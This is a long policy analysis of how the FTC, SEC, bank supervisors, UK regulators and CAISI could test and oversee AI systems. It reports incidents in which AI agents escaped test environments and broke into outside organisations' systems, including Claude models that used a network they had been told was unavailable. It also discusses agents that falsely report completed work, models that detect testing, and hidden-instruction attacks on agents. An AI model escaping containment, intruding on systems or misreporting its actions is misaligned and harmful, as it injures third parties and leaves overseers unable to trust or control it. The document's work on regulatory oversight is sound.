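In April 2026, Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should not become an all-purpose AI regulator. By autumn, he was leading its most ambitious AI investigation so far. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer.

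The background to the inquiry was a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI disclosed that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an official who said the inquiry began "a few weeks ago" but also that it began before the Hugging Face incident. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the official was using "a few weeks" very loosely. If the inquiry did begin before the incident, it was not simply a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure.

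Constantin reports that the FTC also intended to request information from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and is independent of their developers. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) instead names METR as a subject of the investigation, alongside the two companies. As a witness, METR could give the FTC test results that did not come from the developers. If it were a suspect, this small organisation would have to spend time defending itself, and it is hard to see what it sold to consumers that could have misled them.

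Even a friendly request could make METR's work harder. Outside evaluators generally depend on developers for access, and a developer might share less if it expected everything to end up in an enforcement file. But a developer that suddenly cut off its evaluators during an investigation would attract suspicion.

The FTC sent its first formal demands on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each received more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Its request for marketing materials as well suggests that the agency is looking for gaps between what the companies told customers and what they knew. CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

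On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, though the FTC did not name them. By then, the FTC had not announced any charges or confirmed a demand to METR. It planned to send demands to more organisations later.

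Proving a violation may be difficult because many of the incidents involved unreleased models, which no consumer was using or relying on. The FTC could argue that the companies misled customers about their security practices in general, as it did with Nomad, or that letting agents attack other people's systems is an unfair practice. To prove unfairness, it would need to show substantial injury to consumers. A break-in at a software platform might qualify if it exposed users' data, but an intrusion that the operator repaired within an hour might not.

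The FTC's choice of targets also raises questions. Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, and has accused AI firms of frightening the public to win rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Anthropic has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and the demand for testimony came on the day the company was pitching its share offering to them. This doesn't show that the inquiry is unjustified, since both companies had reported serious incidents. But outsiders can't check why investigators chose one company before another. If the FTC ran the same published test on every leading model, outsiders could at least compare the results.

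### What a subpoena can and cannot obtain

The FTC can use its demands to get evidence that no outside tester could produce. Developers have full access to their models' internal activity, can test versions without safeguards, and can use as much computing power as they choose. They also have unpublished results, including from tests of earlier versions that customers may have used. The FTC could learn more about a model's tendency to mislead people from a single internal report than from months of questioning the public chatbot.

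Incident records can show investigators harm that nobody has complained about. Brinsa describes evaluations in which Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The test machines were actually connected, and three Claude models used the connection to get into the systems of three real organisations. The first incidents took place in April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July by reviewing its transcripts. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

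The same episode shows how easily a document can mislead. An FTC lawyer who read only the prompt would have concluded that the test was safely offline. To find the mistake, an engineer, or a lawyer with very good technical advice, had to compare the prompt with the network settings and the record of what the models did.

Testimony can help answer questions that the records leave open. Under oath, an engineer can explain what the team counted as a failure, which tests it abandoned, and whether a manager had seen a bad result before approving an advertisement. The FTC needs to interpret the records correctly even though it doesn't have to prove intent, and often only the people who wrote them can help.

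If a developer never measured how often its assistant falsely reports success, the FTC has no results to demand. The lack of testing helps the FTC's case if the developer advertised the assistant as reliable, because the developer had no basis for the claim. It proves little against a truthful developer whose model is deceptive. The FTC can require written answers and special reports, but it is doubtful that it could use them to make a company run new experiments. It might argue that the model itself is an electronic file that the company must hand over. The agency would then need hardware to run the model and enough security to protect an extremely valuable file.

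Companies can also contest a demand. In March 2026, the FTC refused petitions from three medical organisations to cancel demands it had sent them in an unrelated inquiry, and the dispute was still in court in April. A delay of several months matters more with AI than with most products, because the developer may have retired the model by then. The FTC would have to make sure early on that the developer kept a working copy.

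The volume of records is another obstacle. Walker cites reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents. If FTC staff spent 15 minutes reading the records of each of 20,000 incidents, they would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. They would almost certainly need a language model to sort the records, and someone able to check how many serious incidents it had missed.

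### Money, staff and experts

The FTC has had fewer people to do this work since 2025. Gould (2026), writing as the agency's acting inspector general, reports in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges* that about 250 employees left in fiscal 2025, nearly twice the usual number. The agency, expecting budget cuts, had offered them incentives to leave. It had 1,100 to 1,160 full-time posts for most of the 2010s and hired about 175 people in the early 2020s, so it may have lost close to a fifth of its staff in one year.

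Few people have replaced them. The FTC took on three lawyers between January and September 2025. By February 2026, it had added one more and was hiring another 15, along with 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. The statisticians are the most relevant to model testing, because they could calculate how many conversations a test needs and judge a company's error rates. But the agency also needs statisticians for merger and fraud cases, and Gould does not mention recruiting anyone to test AI.

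Congress gave the FTC $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, about 10% less than the year before. At least $10 million of this must go towards enforcing a new law on the removal of intimate images posted without consent. A large test of an AI agent might use $100,000 of computing, which is less than 0.03% of the agency's budget. With the rest of its money, the FTC could easily afford several such tests a year, but it would struggle to find the people to design them.

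Those people would most likely work in the Office of Technology, which the FTC created in 2023 to give its lawyers in-house technical expertise. In March 2024, the office published a staff report on how law enforcement agencies can build technical capacity, and the January 2025 report on AI partnerships also appeared under its name. The office has a much lower profile now. The FTC's April 2026 testimony names four components that carry out the agency's work, and the Office of Technology is not one of them. The office may well still be advising investigators, since the testimony lists only the main bureaus. But the testimony devotes several pages to AI without mentioning AI testers, though it was a good opportunity to tell Congress about any the agency had.

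Outside experts can fill some of the gap. The FTC regularly hires expert witnesses, and its inspector general has raised their cost as a problem since 2018. Case teams must now justify hiring an outsider when the agency's own experts cannot do the job. The FTC's competition bureau used in-house experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025. The FTC also won $14.6 million to build a data analysis system from the federal technology fund that supported CAISI's predecessor. The system might help staff search a developer's incident records, but Gould discusses it as a way to control expert witness costs and does not connect it with testing AI models.

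The FTC's power to act on what it finds has also shrunk. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover money for consumers under the provision it had mainly used to sue in federal court. The FTC can still ask a court for refunds if a company has broken a specific FTC rule. Otherwise, it must first win an administrative case and then go to court, which is slow and expensive. It also has to estimate consumers' losses. For the assistant that falsely reports cancellations, this would mean estimating how many people it misled and how long they went on paying. So the FTC might need a failure rate to get refunds even if it could prove the violation without one.

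State attorneys general can sometimes recover money where the FTC cannot, so the agency has begun to work with them. On the day the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

### Whether an enforcer needs a laboratory

Many lawyers would reply that the FTC needs evidence and good experts far more than it needs its own testing laboratory, and the agency's ordinary work supports that view. In April 2026, it took action against TruHeight, which claimed that its supplements would make children grow taller. The FTC could challenge those claims as unsubstantiated without running a trial. By the same logic, a developer that advertises a model as safe should have to produce its tests, and the FTC can pay a specialist to find any flaws in them.

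This reply is largely right about companies' claims. The FTC needed no laboratory for its DoNotPay case, and for Workado it needed only a small test that someone else could run. With a laboratory, FTC staff might even waste months measuring a chatbot's error rate when the developer already has a better estimate in its files.

It is less convincing about a model's conduct. Developers have no general duty under the FTC's rules to test for deception, so a careful company may hold damaging evidence that a careless one never collected. An agency that relies entirely on company files will find it easier to build cases against the careful companies. Hiring outside experts is also harder in AI than in nutrition, where many university researchers have never worked for a supplement company. Many of the people who can test frontier models work for developers, used to work for them, or need their permission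 for access. METR is one of the best-known exceptions, and the FTC has made it part of the investigation.

Lawyers also usually hire outside experts late, once a case has taken shape. But the most useful technical decisions come at the start, when someone has to decide which model versions the company must preserve, which logs to request and how to tell if a test is missing. An investigator who asks for "all safety evaluations" may receive thousands of files and still not get the transcripts or the grader's instructions needed to judge the results.

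The FTC would therefore benefit from a few staff who have run behavioural evaluations themselves, even if it never builds a laboratory. They could draft the technical parts of a demand, check a company's results with a few hundred conversations of their own, and supervise an outside expert when a case needs a larger test. They would also have work after a case ended. The FTC's proposed order against Illuminate would require the company to run a security programme and have it assessed every two years. If the agency obtained a similar order against an AI developer, someone on its staff would have to read each assessment and decide whether the testing was adequate.

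## How securities and bank supervisors check the models that firms use

Examiners from the SEC and the bank supervisors can visit a registered adviser or a bank, read its internal records and question its staff before anything has gone wrong, whereas the FTC often has to wait for a complaint. They can therefore see early how firms use AI, but they mostly examine the firms' statements and procedures.

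### The evidence behind the SEC's AI cases

The SEC's first two AI cases, in March 2024, were against investment advisers that advertised AI they did not have. Delphia claimed to use machine learning to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It began collecting data for this in 2019 but never applied AI to it, PLANADVISER reported. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a total of $400,000. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said both firms had told clients they were using AI in certain ways "when, in fact, they were not" (Carrier Management, 2024).

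To prove this, the SEC needed the firms' marketing and evidence that the advertised technology did not exist. SEC examiners had identified Delphia's problem in 2021, well before the settlement. This shows the value of routine examinations, because a client could hardly have discovered the problem. But it was also easy to find, since an examiner only had to ask to see the system.

The 2025 cases involved products that existed. Presto sold a voice assistant for taking drive-through orders and said the product removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the SEC and federal prosecutors, almost none of the purchases were automated, and contractors in the Philippines completed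 them by hand.

These two cases came closest to measuring what an AI system does, but the measurement was only how often a person had finished the job. The companies' own records showed this, so nobody had to place test orders with Presto's assistant or work out why it failed.

Other cases have needed even less evidence about AI. Seward & Kissel (2024), another law firm, describes a settlement with an adviser over claims that AI ran its automated trading. The SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) records a default judgment for the agency over misstatements in a registration form. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) describes an August 2026 settlement with a start-up over its projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, a case the agency could have brought against a company in any industry.

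A behavioural evaluation would be useful in a case about how an AI product treats customers. If a brokerage promised that its chatbot never favoured funds that paid the brokerage more, the SEC could run the same conversations with different commissions and compare the recommendations. In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and advisers to run similar tests themselves on technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, to find out whether it put the firm's interests first. They would have had to test the technology before using it and periodically afterwards. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Industry critics reasonably objected that the rule was far too broad, since its definition of covered technology could have included fairly ordinary software, but nothing narrower has replaced it.

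### What SEC examiners ask about AI

The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 direct examiners to check whether firms describe their AI accurately. Examiners also check whether firms have adequate policies for supervising AI in areas such as fraud detection, back-office work and trading. They consider whether automated advice suits the investor's profile and stated goals.

That last check is about behaviour, which an examiner couldn't learn about from the firm's suitability policy alone. An examiner could do the check fairly well by reading a sample of real recommendations. With a sample of 100, they would probably miss rare bad advice, but they would notice a chatbot that routinely recommended risky funds to retired people.

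The SEC has fewer people to do such work, with about 4,200 employees in May 2025, down from about 5,000 the year before. In August 2025, it set up an AI task force under Valerie Szczepanik, its new chief AI officer, mainly to help its own staff use AI. The task force might still help indirectly with checking firms' models. An examiner with a good internal language model could sort through thousands of a brokerage's chatbot transcripts, provided that someone had checked how many bad ones the model missed.

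Examiners also have access only to registered firms. A brokerage must hand over its own records, but the developer that supplies its model is usually not registered with the SEC and has no duty to open its files to examiners. The SEC could subpoena the developer in a formal investigation, but by then it would already suspect a violation.

### How model risk management works

Bank supervisors have a more developed method. They began to formalise it because banks relied on fallible statistical models for large decisions, such as whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

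A bank that uses a model to predict which credit card customers will default, for example, first records the model in an inventory, with its purpose, owner and known limitations. The bank then decides how important the model is, because a model that sets credit limits for millions of cards needs closer attention than one that helps plan a branch's opening hours.

People who did not build the model then validate it. They first check its conceptual soundness, which means whether its design and data suit its purpose. For example, if the developers used only data from years of low unemployment, the model may badly underestimate defaults in a recession. They also compare the model's predictions with what happened, which supervisors call outcomes analysis. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, the gap indicates a problem.

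Once the model is in use, the bank keeps monitoring it, because customers and economic conditions change. The 2011 guidance told banks to review each model at least once a year.

These checks depend on what supervisors call "effective challenge". The people who criticise the model must have enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed.

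After the bank's validators have done their work, a bank examiner reads the model inventory and some of the validation reports, asks why the bank considered a weakness acceptable, and checks whether anyone corrected the problems the validators found. Examiners do not normally rebuild or run the models themselves. The system works because the bank employs the testers and the supervisor judges whether they did the job properly, which takes far fewer supervisors than testing the models directly would.

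### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the basic steps but gives banks more freedom in how they carry them out. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It puts more weight on how rigorous validators' reviews are than on where validators sit in the organisation, and it lets the timing of validation vary with the model. A bank that urgently needs a model can use it before validation if the bank adds controls such as limits on use. The OCC also withdrew the handbook booklet that its examiners had used for model risk.

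Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but according to a footnote they may still act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. An examiner therefore still has a legal basis for dealing with a dangerous model, though showing that a practice threatens a bank's soundness is harder than showing that the bank skipped a step in a manual.

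Another footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents. Even without it, chatbots would fit the guidance poorly because they produce sentences, and the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", such as the probability that a borrower will default.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the exclusion leaves bankers to work out many concerns about AI for themselves. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion more narrowly, saying that generative AI tools are still subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to everything a bank does. Both are right, but general expectations give an examiner little help in deciding whether 500 test conversations were enough.

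The OCC filled part of the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The document, which the OCC (2026) says it prepared with the help of AI, covers banks' use of AI in areas such as customer service and lending. Its 16 components include testing, vendor risk and performance monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), some model risk principles may be "instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to adapt those principles for systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor continuously updates. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

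The OCC's framework describes the problem well but imposes no duties. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

The framework ranks AI uses by what could happen if they fail, not by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This is sensible for most failures but could underrate deception. A drafting assistant that leaves the worst finding out of an audit summary for managers could do a lot of damage, even though it only has permission to write.

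State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use when inspecting AI (Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have usable tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. His argument is most convincing for questions about who is responsible for a system and who can turn it off.

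*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination. Examiners ask what technical limits a bank has placed on its models, how people review the output, who can step in during a failure, and whether the bank has a "kill switch". They also ask whether AI tools use information they aren't permitted to see. For now, the agencies treat this mostly as fact-finding. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that the agencies should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

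### Validating a customer-service agent

Suppose a bank builds a customer-service agent on a vendor's frontier model. Customers tell the agent about card payments they didn't make, and it opens a dispute in the bank's system. US law generally gives the bank ten business days from the customer's report to investigate. If the agent says it has opened a dispute when it hasn't, the customer may wait for weeks and the bank may break the law without knowing it.

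The bank can easily add the agent to its inventory, but the entry would need more than the model's name. The agent's behaviour also depends on the bank's instructions, the tools it can use, and the vendor's filters, and a change to any of these could change what it tells customers.

Validation fails most clearly on conceptual soundness. The bank's validators do not know what data the vendor used, how it rewarded the model in training, or what happens inside the model when a tool fails, which the vendor may not fully understand either. For the models it does cover, the April guidance accepts that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but it still tells banks to develop an understanding of the vendor's design and development data. If a model predicts defaults, a bank can largely make up for missing information by comparing the predictions with actual defaults. An agent's good record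 on ordinary disputes is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

The vendor's published safety report helps a little. It might show that the model sometimes misreports its own work. But the vendor tested a general model, usually without this bank's instructions and tools, so the bank can't tell from the report how often the agent will misreport a dispute.

Outcomes analysis can work well for statements an agent makes about its own actions. The bank's system records every dispute, so the bank can search for every conversation in which the agent said it had opened one and check for a matching record, without relying on a sample. If the agent makes this statement to 10,000 customers a month and is wrong once in 10,000 times, the bank should find about one case a month. An outside tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate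 that high, and would be testing a copy of the system. The FTC could also ask a company to compare its agent's statements with its records.

The method does not work for statements that have no matching record. If the agent discourages a customer from disputing a payment by exaggerating how long a dispute takes, the records show only that she did not open one. To find such cases, the bank would have to grade conversations. It could also run paired tests that vary whether the instructions reward the agent for keeping disputes low. The bank is well placed to do this because it writes the instructions, controls the tools and has thousands of real conversations on which to base the tests. It can show that the agent misleads customers more often under one set of instructions than another, without needing to see inside the model.

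A bank's validation results describe the version of the model it tested, but the bank cannot stop the vendor from changing the model. Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, but they eventually retire it and may change filters or other safeguards in the meantime.

Retesting after an update takes many conversations but not much money. Suppose the old version gave a misleading answer in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the update doubled that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 23,500 independent test conversations with each version. At 5 cents for a short exchange, that is about $1,200 per version, plus grading, which the bank could afford every month. But the bank can retest before customers use the new version only if the vendor gives notice and keeps both versions available for long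 enough. Otherwise, the bank can't validate the new version in advance and can only monitor it once customers are using it.

So the terms of the bank's contract with the vendor determine whether a worthwhile test is possible. An examiner could ask whether the vendor has promised to give notice of changes, how long the bank can stay on a version, and whether the bank can obtain reasoning traces. A small bank would probably have little success demanding better terms by itself, since it is a minor customer of a very large vendor.

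Supervisors can see how the same model behaves at many banks, which no single bank can do. If 20 banks each ran 1,500 test conversations with no failures, each could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 500. Their combined 30,000 conversations could rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. The results would not combine perfectly, because each bank gives its agent different instructions and tools. But if agents at six banks started misreporting disputes in the same week, the cause would probably be the shared model, and the supervisor might be the only one able to notice the pattern. To make these comparisons, supervisors would have to ask banks to define and count failures in the same way, which their current questions about governance do not require.

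### Limits on the supervisors' reach

The GAO's 2025 review of AI in financial services found that bank supervisors generally look at AI as part of broader examinations. According to Orrick's *GAO Report Reveals How Financial Institutions (And Their Regulators) Are Using AI* (2025), the agencies told the GAO that they review AI when they examine a bank's safety and soundness, information technology or legal compliance. This makes sense, because a bad lending decision is a lending problem whether or not AI made it. It also means that the examiner asking about a chatbot may be a generalist with many other things to check.

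The most serious gap that the GAO identified was that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, cannot examine the technology companies that credit unions increasingly rely on for AI. The GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving the agency this power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. If a credit union bought the dispute agent from a vendor, the agency could examine the credit union but not the vendor, which would have most of the relevant information.

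The GAO also concluded that the NCUA's guidance on model risk was "limited in scope and detail", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *GAO report finds NCUA lacks tools to aid AI oversight*. It recommended an update. The NCUA has since compiled a page of resources to help credit unions vet AI vendors. That might help credit unions ask better questions before they sign a contract, but it does not give the agency access to the vendors.

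Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, the three federal bank agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks as if the banks performed the services themselves. They have mostly used this power on companies such as payment processors and suppliers of core banking software. It is less clear whether the law covers frontier AI developers, since it was written for services such as bookkeeping and processing deposits. It seems more likely to cover a company that runs a complete customer-service operation for banks than a developer that sells access to a general model. If the agencies established that the law covers developers, they could examine one without first suspecting it of a violation, which the SEC cannot do.

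They would still need staff to send. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve announced plans to cut its supervision division in Washington by about 30%, to roughly 350 posts, by the end of 2026. The cuts might leave its statistical staff largely intact, and examiners at the regional Reserve Banks are a separate group. But it would be hard to start a team for testing language models in a division that is shrinking this much.

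It may also become harder for supervisors to act on the problems they find. In October 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked the agencies to drop recent policies that raise the threshold for criticising banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI. The agencies argue that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. That complaint is fair for some model risk reviews, which could become exercises in checking documents. But weak testing of a chatbot can look like a paperwork problem until it harms someone, so an examiner who has to show a serious financial risk before criticising a bank may have to wait for that harm.

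### Live testing in the United Kingdom

British regulators have done more to get AI systems tested. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, runs two schemes for AI. The Bank of England, which supervises banks' safety, runs a much older programme, CBEST, in which hired hackers attack banks with the banks' consent.

| Scheme | Who runs the tests | What they test | What becomes public |
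|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | Firms, using computing power from Nvidia | Early prototypes, away from real customers | Who takes part and, broadly, what they are building |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Firms, with advice from the FCA and Advai, a company that specialises in testing AI | Systems that are ready for customers or already in use | Who takes part, with general lessons to follow |
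| CBEST | Approved private security companies, under the regulators' oversight | Banks' defences, on their live systems | Yearly findings that do not name banks |

Live Testing is the closest of the three to a behavioural evaluation of a chatbot. The FCA announced its first group of firms in December 2025, including Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The firms remain responsible for their systems, and taking part does not mean the FCA has approved them. The FCA looks at the whole system, including its instructions and the people who supervise it, much as the FDA would judge a finished device rather than a foundation model.

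Testing with real customers largely avoids the problem of models detecting that they are being tested. It also puts customers at some risk, so firms start with small trials. A trial of 2,000 conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 670. Firms also take part voluntarily, and a bank that suspected its chatbot of misleading people would have good reason not to apply. The FCA can therefore learn a lot about testing at careful firms, but much less about testing at careless ones.

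Neither scheme lets outsiders check the results for a particular product. General lessons can help other banks design better tests, but customers and other regulators cannot learn from them how often NatWest's system gets something wrong. The FCA can reasonably argue that few firms would volunteer if it published their failures. It could still publish the number of trials and the failure rates without naming the firms.

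The Bank of England's rules on model risk took effect in May 2024 for the larger banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Unlike the American ones, they do not exempt generative AI, and they recognise that a model's output can be qualitative. A British validator therefore has a firmer basis for insisting on a review of a chatbot, although the vendor is no more likely to explain how its model works. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in November 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Many attributed this to their reliance on models from other companies.

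In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators for what it called a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, and warned that this exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee wanted stress tests built around AI, and clearer guidance from the FCA on how existing consumer protection rules apply. It also pressed the government to use a law that lets regulators oversee technology companies that the financial system depends on. The government had not yet designated any company under that law.

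The FCA has responded to such criticism by saying that its existing rules already cover AI and that detailed new ones would soon be out of date. The Bank first told the committee that it had already taken active steps to assess the risks. The FCA is probably right about detailed rules, since a rule written for the chatbots of 2024 would have been of little use for agents. But that objection does not apply to stress tests, which would produce evidence that the regulators do not have. The power over technology companies might matter more than detailed rules or stress tests, because it would let regulators deal directly with the supplier of a model, while Live Testing reaches only the banks that use it.

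### Claude Mythos and the question of access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Banks run a lot of old software, and the authorities worried mainly about how attackers could use such a model's capabilities. They paid much less attention to whether Mythos would deceive its users.

On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure that banks knew about the cyber risks of Anthropic's new model and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting and said the officials "went through the cyber risks"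 (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)). The officials could have given this warning without testing the model, and neither account suggests that the Treasury or the Federal Reserve had tested it.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, started by gathering information about Anthropic's Mythos model. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reported in mid-April that the ECB planned to ask banks how prepared they were. But the banks had no access to Mythos either. Michael Theurer of Germany's central bank said that the banks understood the threat but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". Becker, who reported his remarks for Reuters, also mentions a survey that found authorities lagging significantly behind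 financial firms. StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access to Anthropic's Mythos* says that Theurer wanted an official European request for access. It adds that only one bank was in the first group to receive the model, and that Anthropic reportedly planned to include European banks soon.

By mid-May, large US banks had access to Mythos and were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found. Euro-area banks were still waiting for access, but Frank Elderson, a senior ECB supervisor, told them that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to Pape (2026), the ECB told banks later that month to speed up their software repairs, while US regulators set no formal expectations.

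The difference in access affected supervisors as well as banks. A US examiner could ask a bank what Mythos had found in its systems, how serious the weaknesses were and how quickly the bank had fixed them. The ECB has similar powers, but the banks it supervises had no such findings to show. Its supervisors could therefore judge how fast a bank repaired known faults, but not how many unknown faults an attacker with Mythos would find.

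Even the US examiner would have learned more about the bank than about Mythos. A list of weaknesses shows that Mythos can find them, but not whether it reported everything it found or would stay within the systems it had permission to search. To check its reporting, a tester could plant known weaknesses in a copy of a bank's system and see which ones Mythos left out. Checking whether it stays within its permitted area would require an isolated network with tempting targets just outside that area. UK AISI ran its own tests of Mythos, but no financial authority appears to have done so.

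*AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, a paper from IEP@BU at Bocconi University in Milan, proposes a single, quick review of the largest banks, led by the ECB's supervisors, with technical help from outside and if possible from Anthropic. The findings would carry weight because they would count towards the annual review that helps set each bank's capital requirements. The proposal's weakness is its reliance on Anthropic, which would be helping to measure a danger that its own product creates and would know far more about the model than the supervisors checking its work.

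A supervisor could reduce that dependence by building on CBEST, in which approved security companies already attack British banks' live systems under the regulators' oversight. Many of these companies could learn to use a model like Mythos in their attacks. The supervisor would choose the targets and see the results without needing its own hackers. It would still need Anthropic's permission to use the model, and much stricter containment than a human attacker requires, given what AI agents did during UK AISI's tests that summer.

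By October 2026, supervisors were asking about banks' own AI agents as well as attackers' models. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology, whether AI agents helped to defend their networks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. A recovery plan helps whatever the cause of the failure, so a bank can have a good one without anyone knowing how its agents behave. The question about control is harder to answer honestly without a test. JPMorgan, for example, planned to deploy agents that work for hours without human intervention, and an examiner who asks whether the bank can stop one should probably ask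 for a demonstration.

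## What the US government's central evaluator gives other agencies

An agency without its own testers could ask another part of the government to test a model for it. In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, which sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI has skilled staff and good access to frontier models, but almost all of its known help has gone to national security agencies and the office that buys AI for the government.

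### How CAISI gets access to models

CAISI cannot demand a model from a developer, so it relies on voluntary agreements. One of the main types, described in a March presentation (NIST, 2026), is a memorandum of understanding that gives CAISI access to a developer's models before and after release and lets the two sides share results in confidence. It also waives the developer's terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to get around the model's safeguards. An FTC investigator who tried this through an ordinary account might break the developer's rules and lose the account.

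In March, CAISI had memoranda with three frontier developers, UK AISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Its research agreements with outside organisations, including METR and the data company Scale AI, give it private benchmarks and data.

CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and CAISI can test them in classified settings. No sectoral regulator is known to have comparable access.

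Most of CAISI's tests measure capabilities, such as writing software or answering questions that could help someone make a chemical weapon. CAISI also studies how attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. For this, it built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models, and later published its testing code. A bank examiner could adapt that code to check whether an AI customer-service agent obeys instructions a fraudster has hidden in a message.

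CAISI has done less work on deception, although some of its research is closely related. It has published a study of agents that cheat on standard tests, and has reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. A securities regulator could use a similar test to find out whether a brokerage's chatbot favours in-house funds. CAISI probably has the skills to run such a test, but it has applied them to a national security concern.

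### What CAISI measured in DeepSeek V4 Pro

One of the last evaluations CAISI published shows its methods in some detail. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so CAISI could run it on rented chips without the company's permission. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure that a faulty set-up wasn't lowering the scores.

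DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put the gap at about eight months. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on a private test that CAISI built, which involved translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

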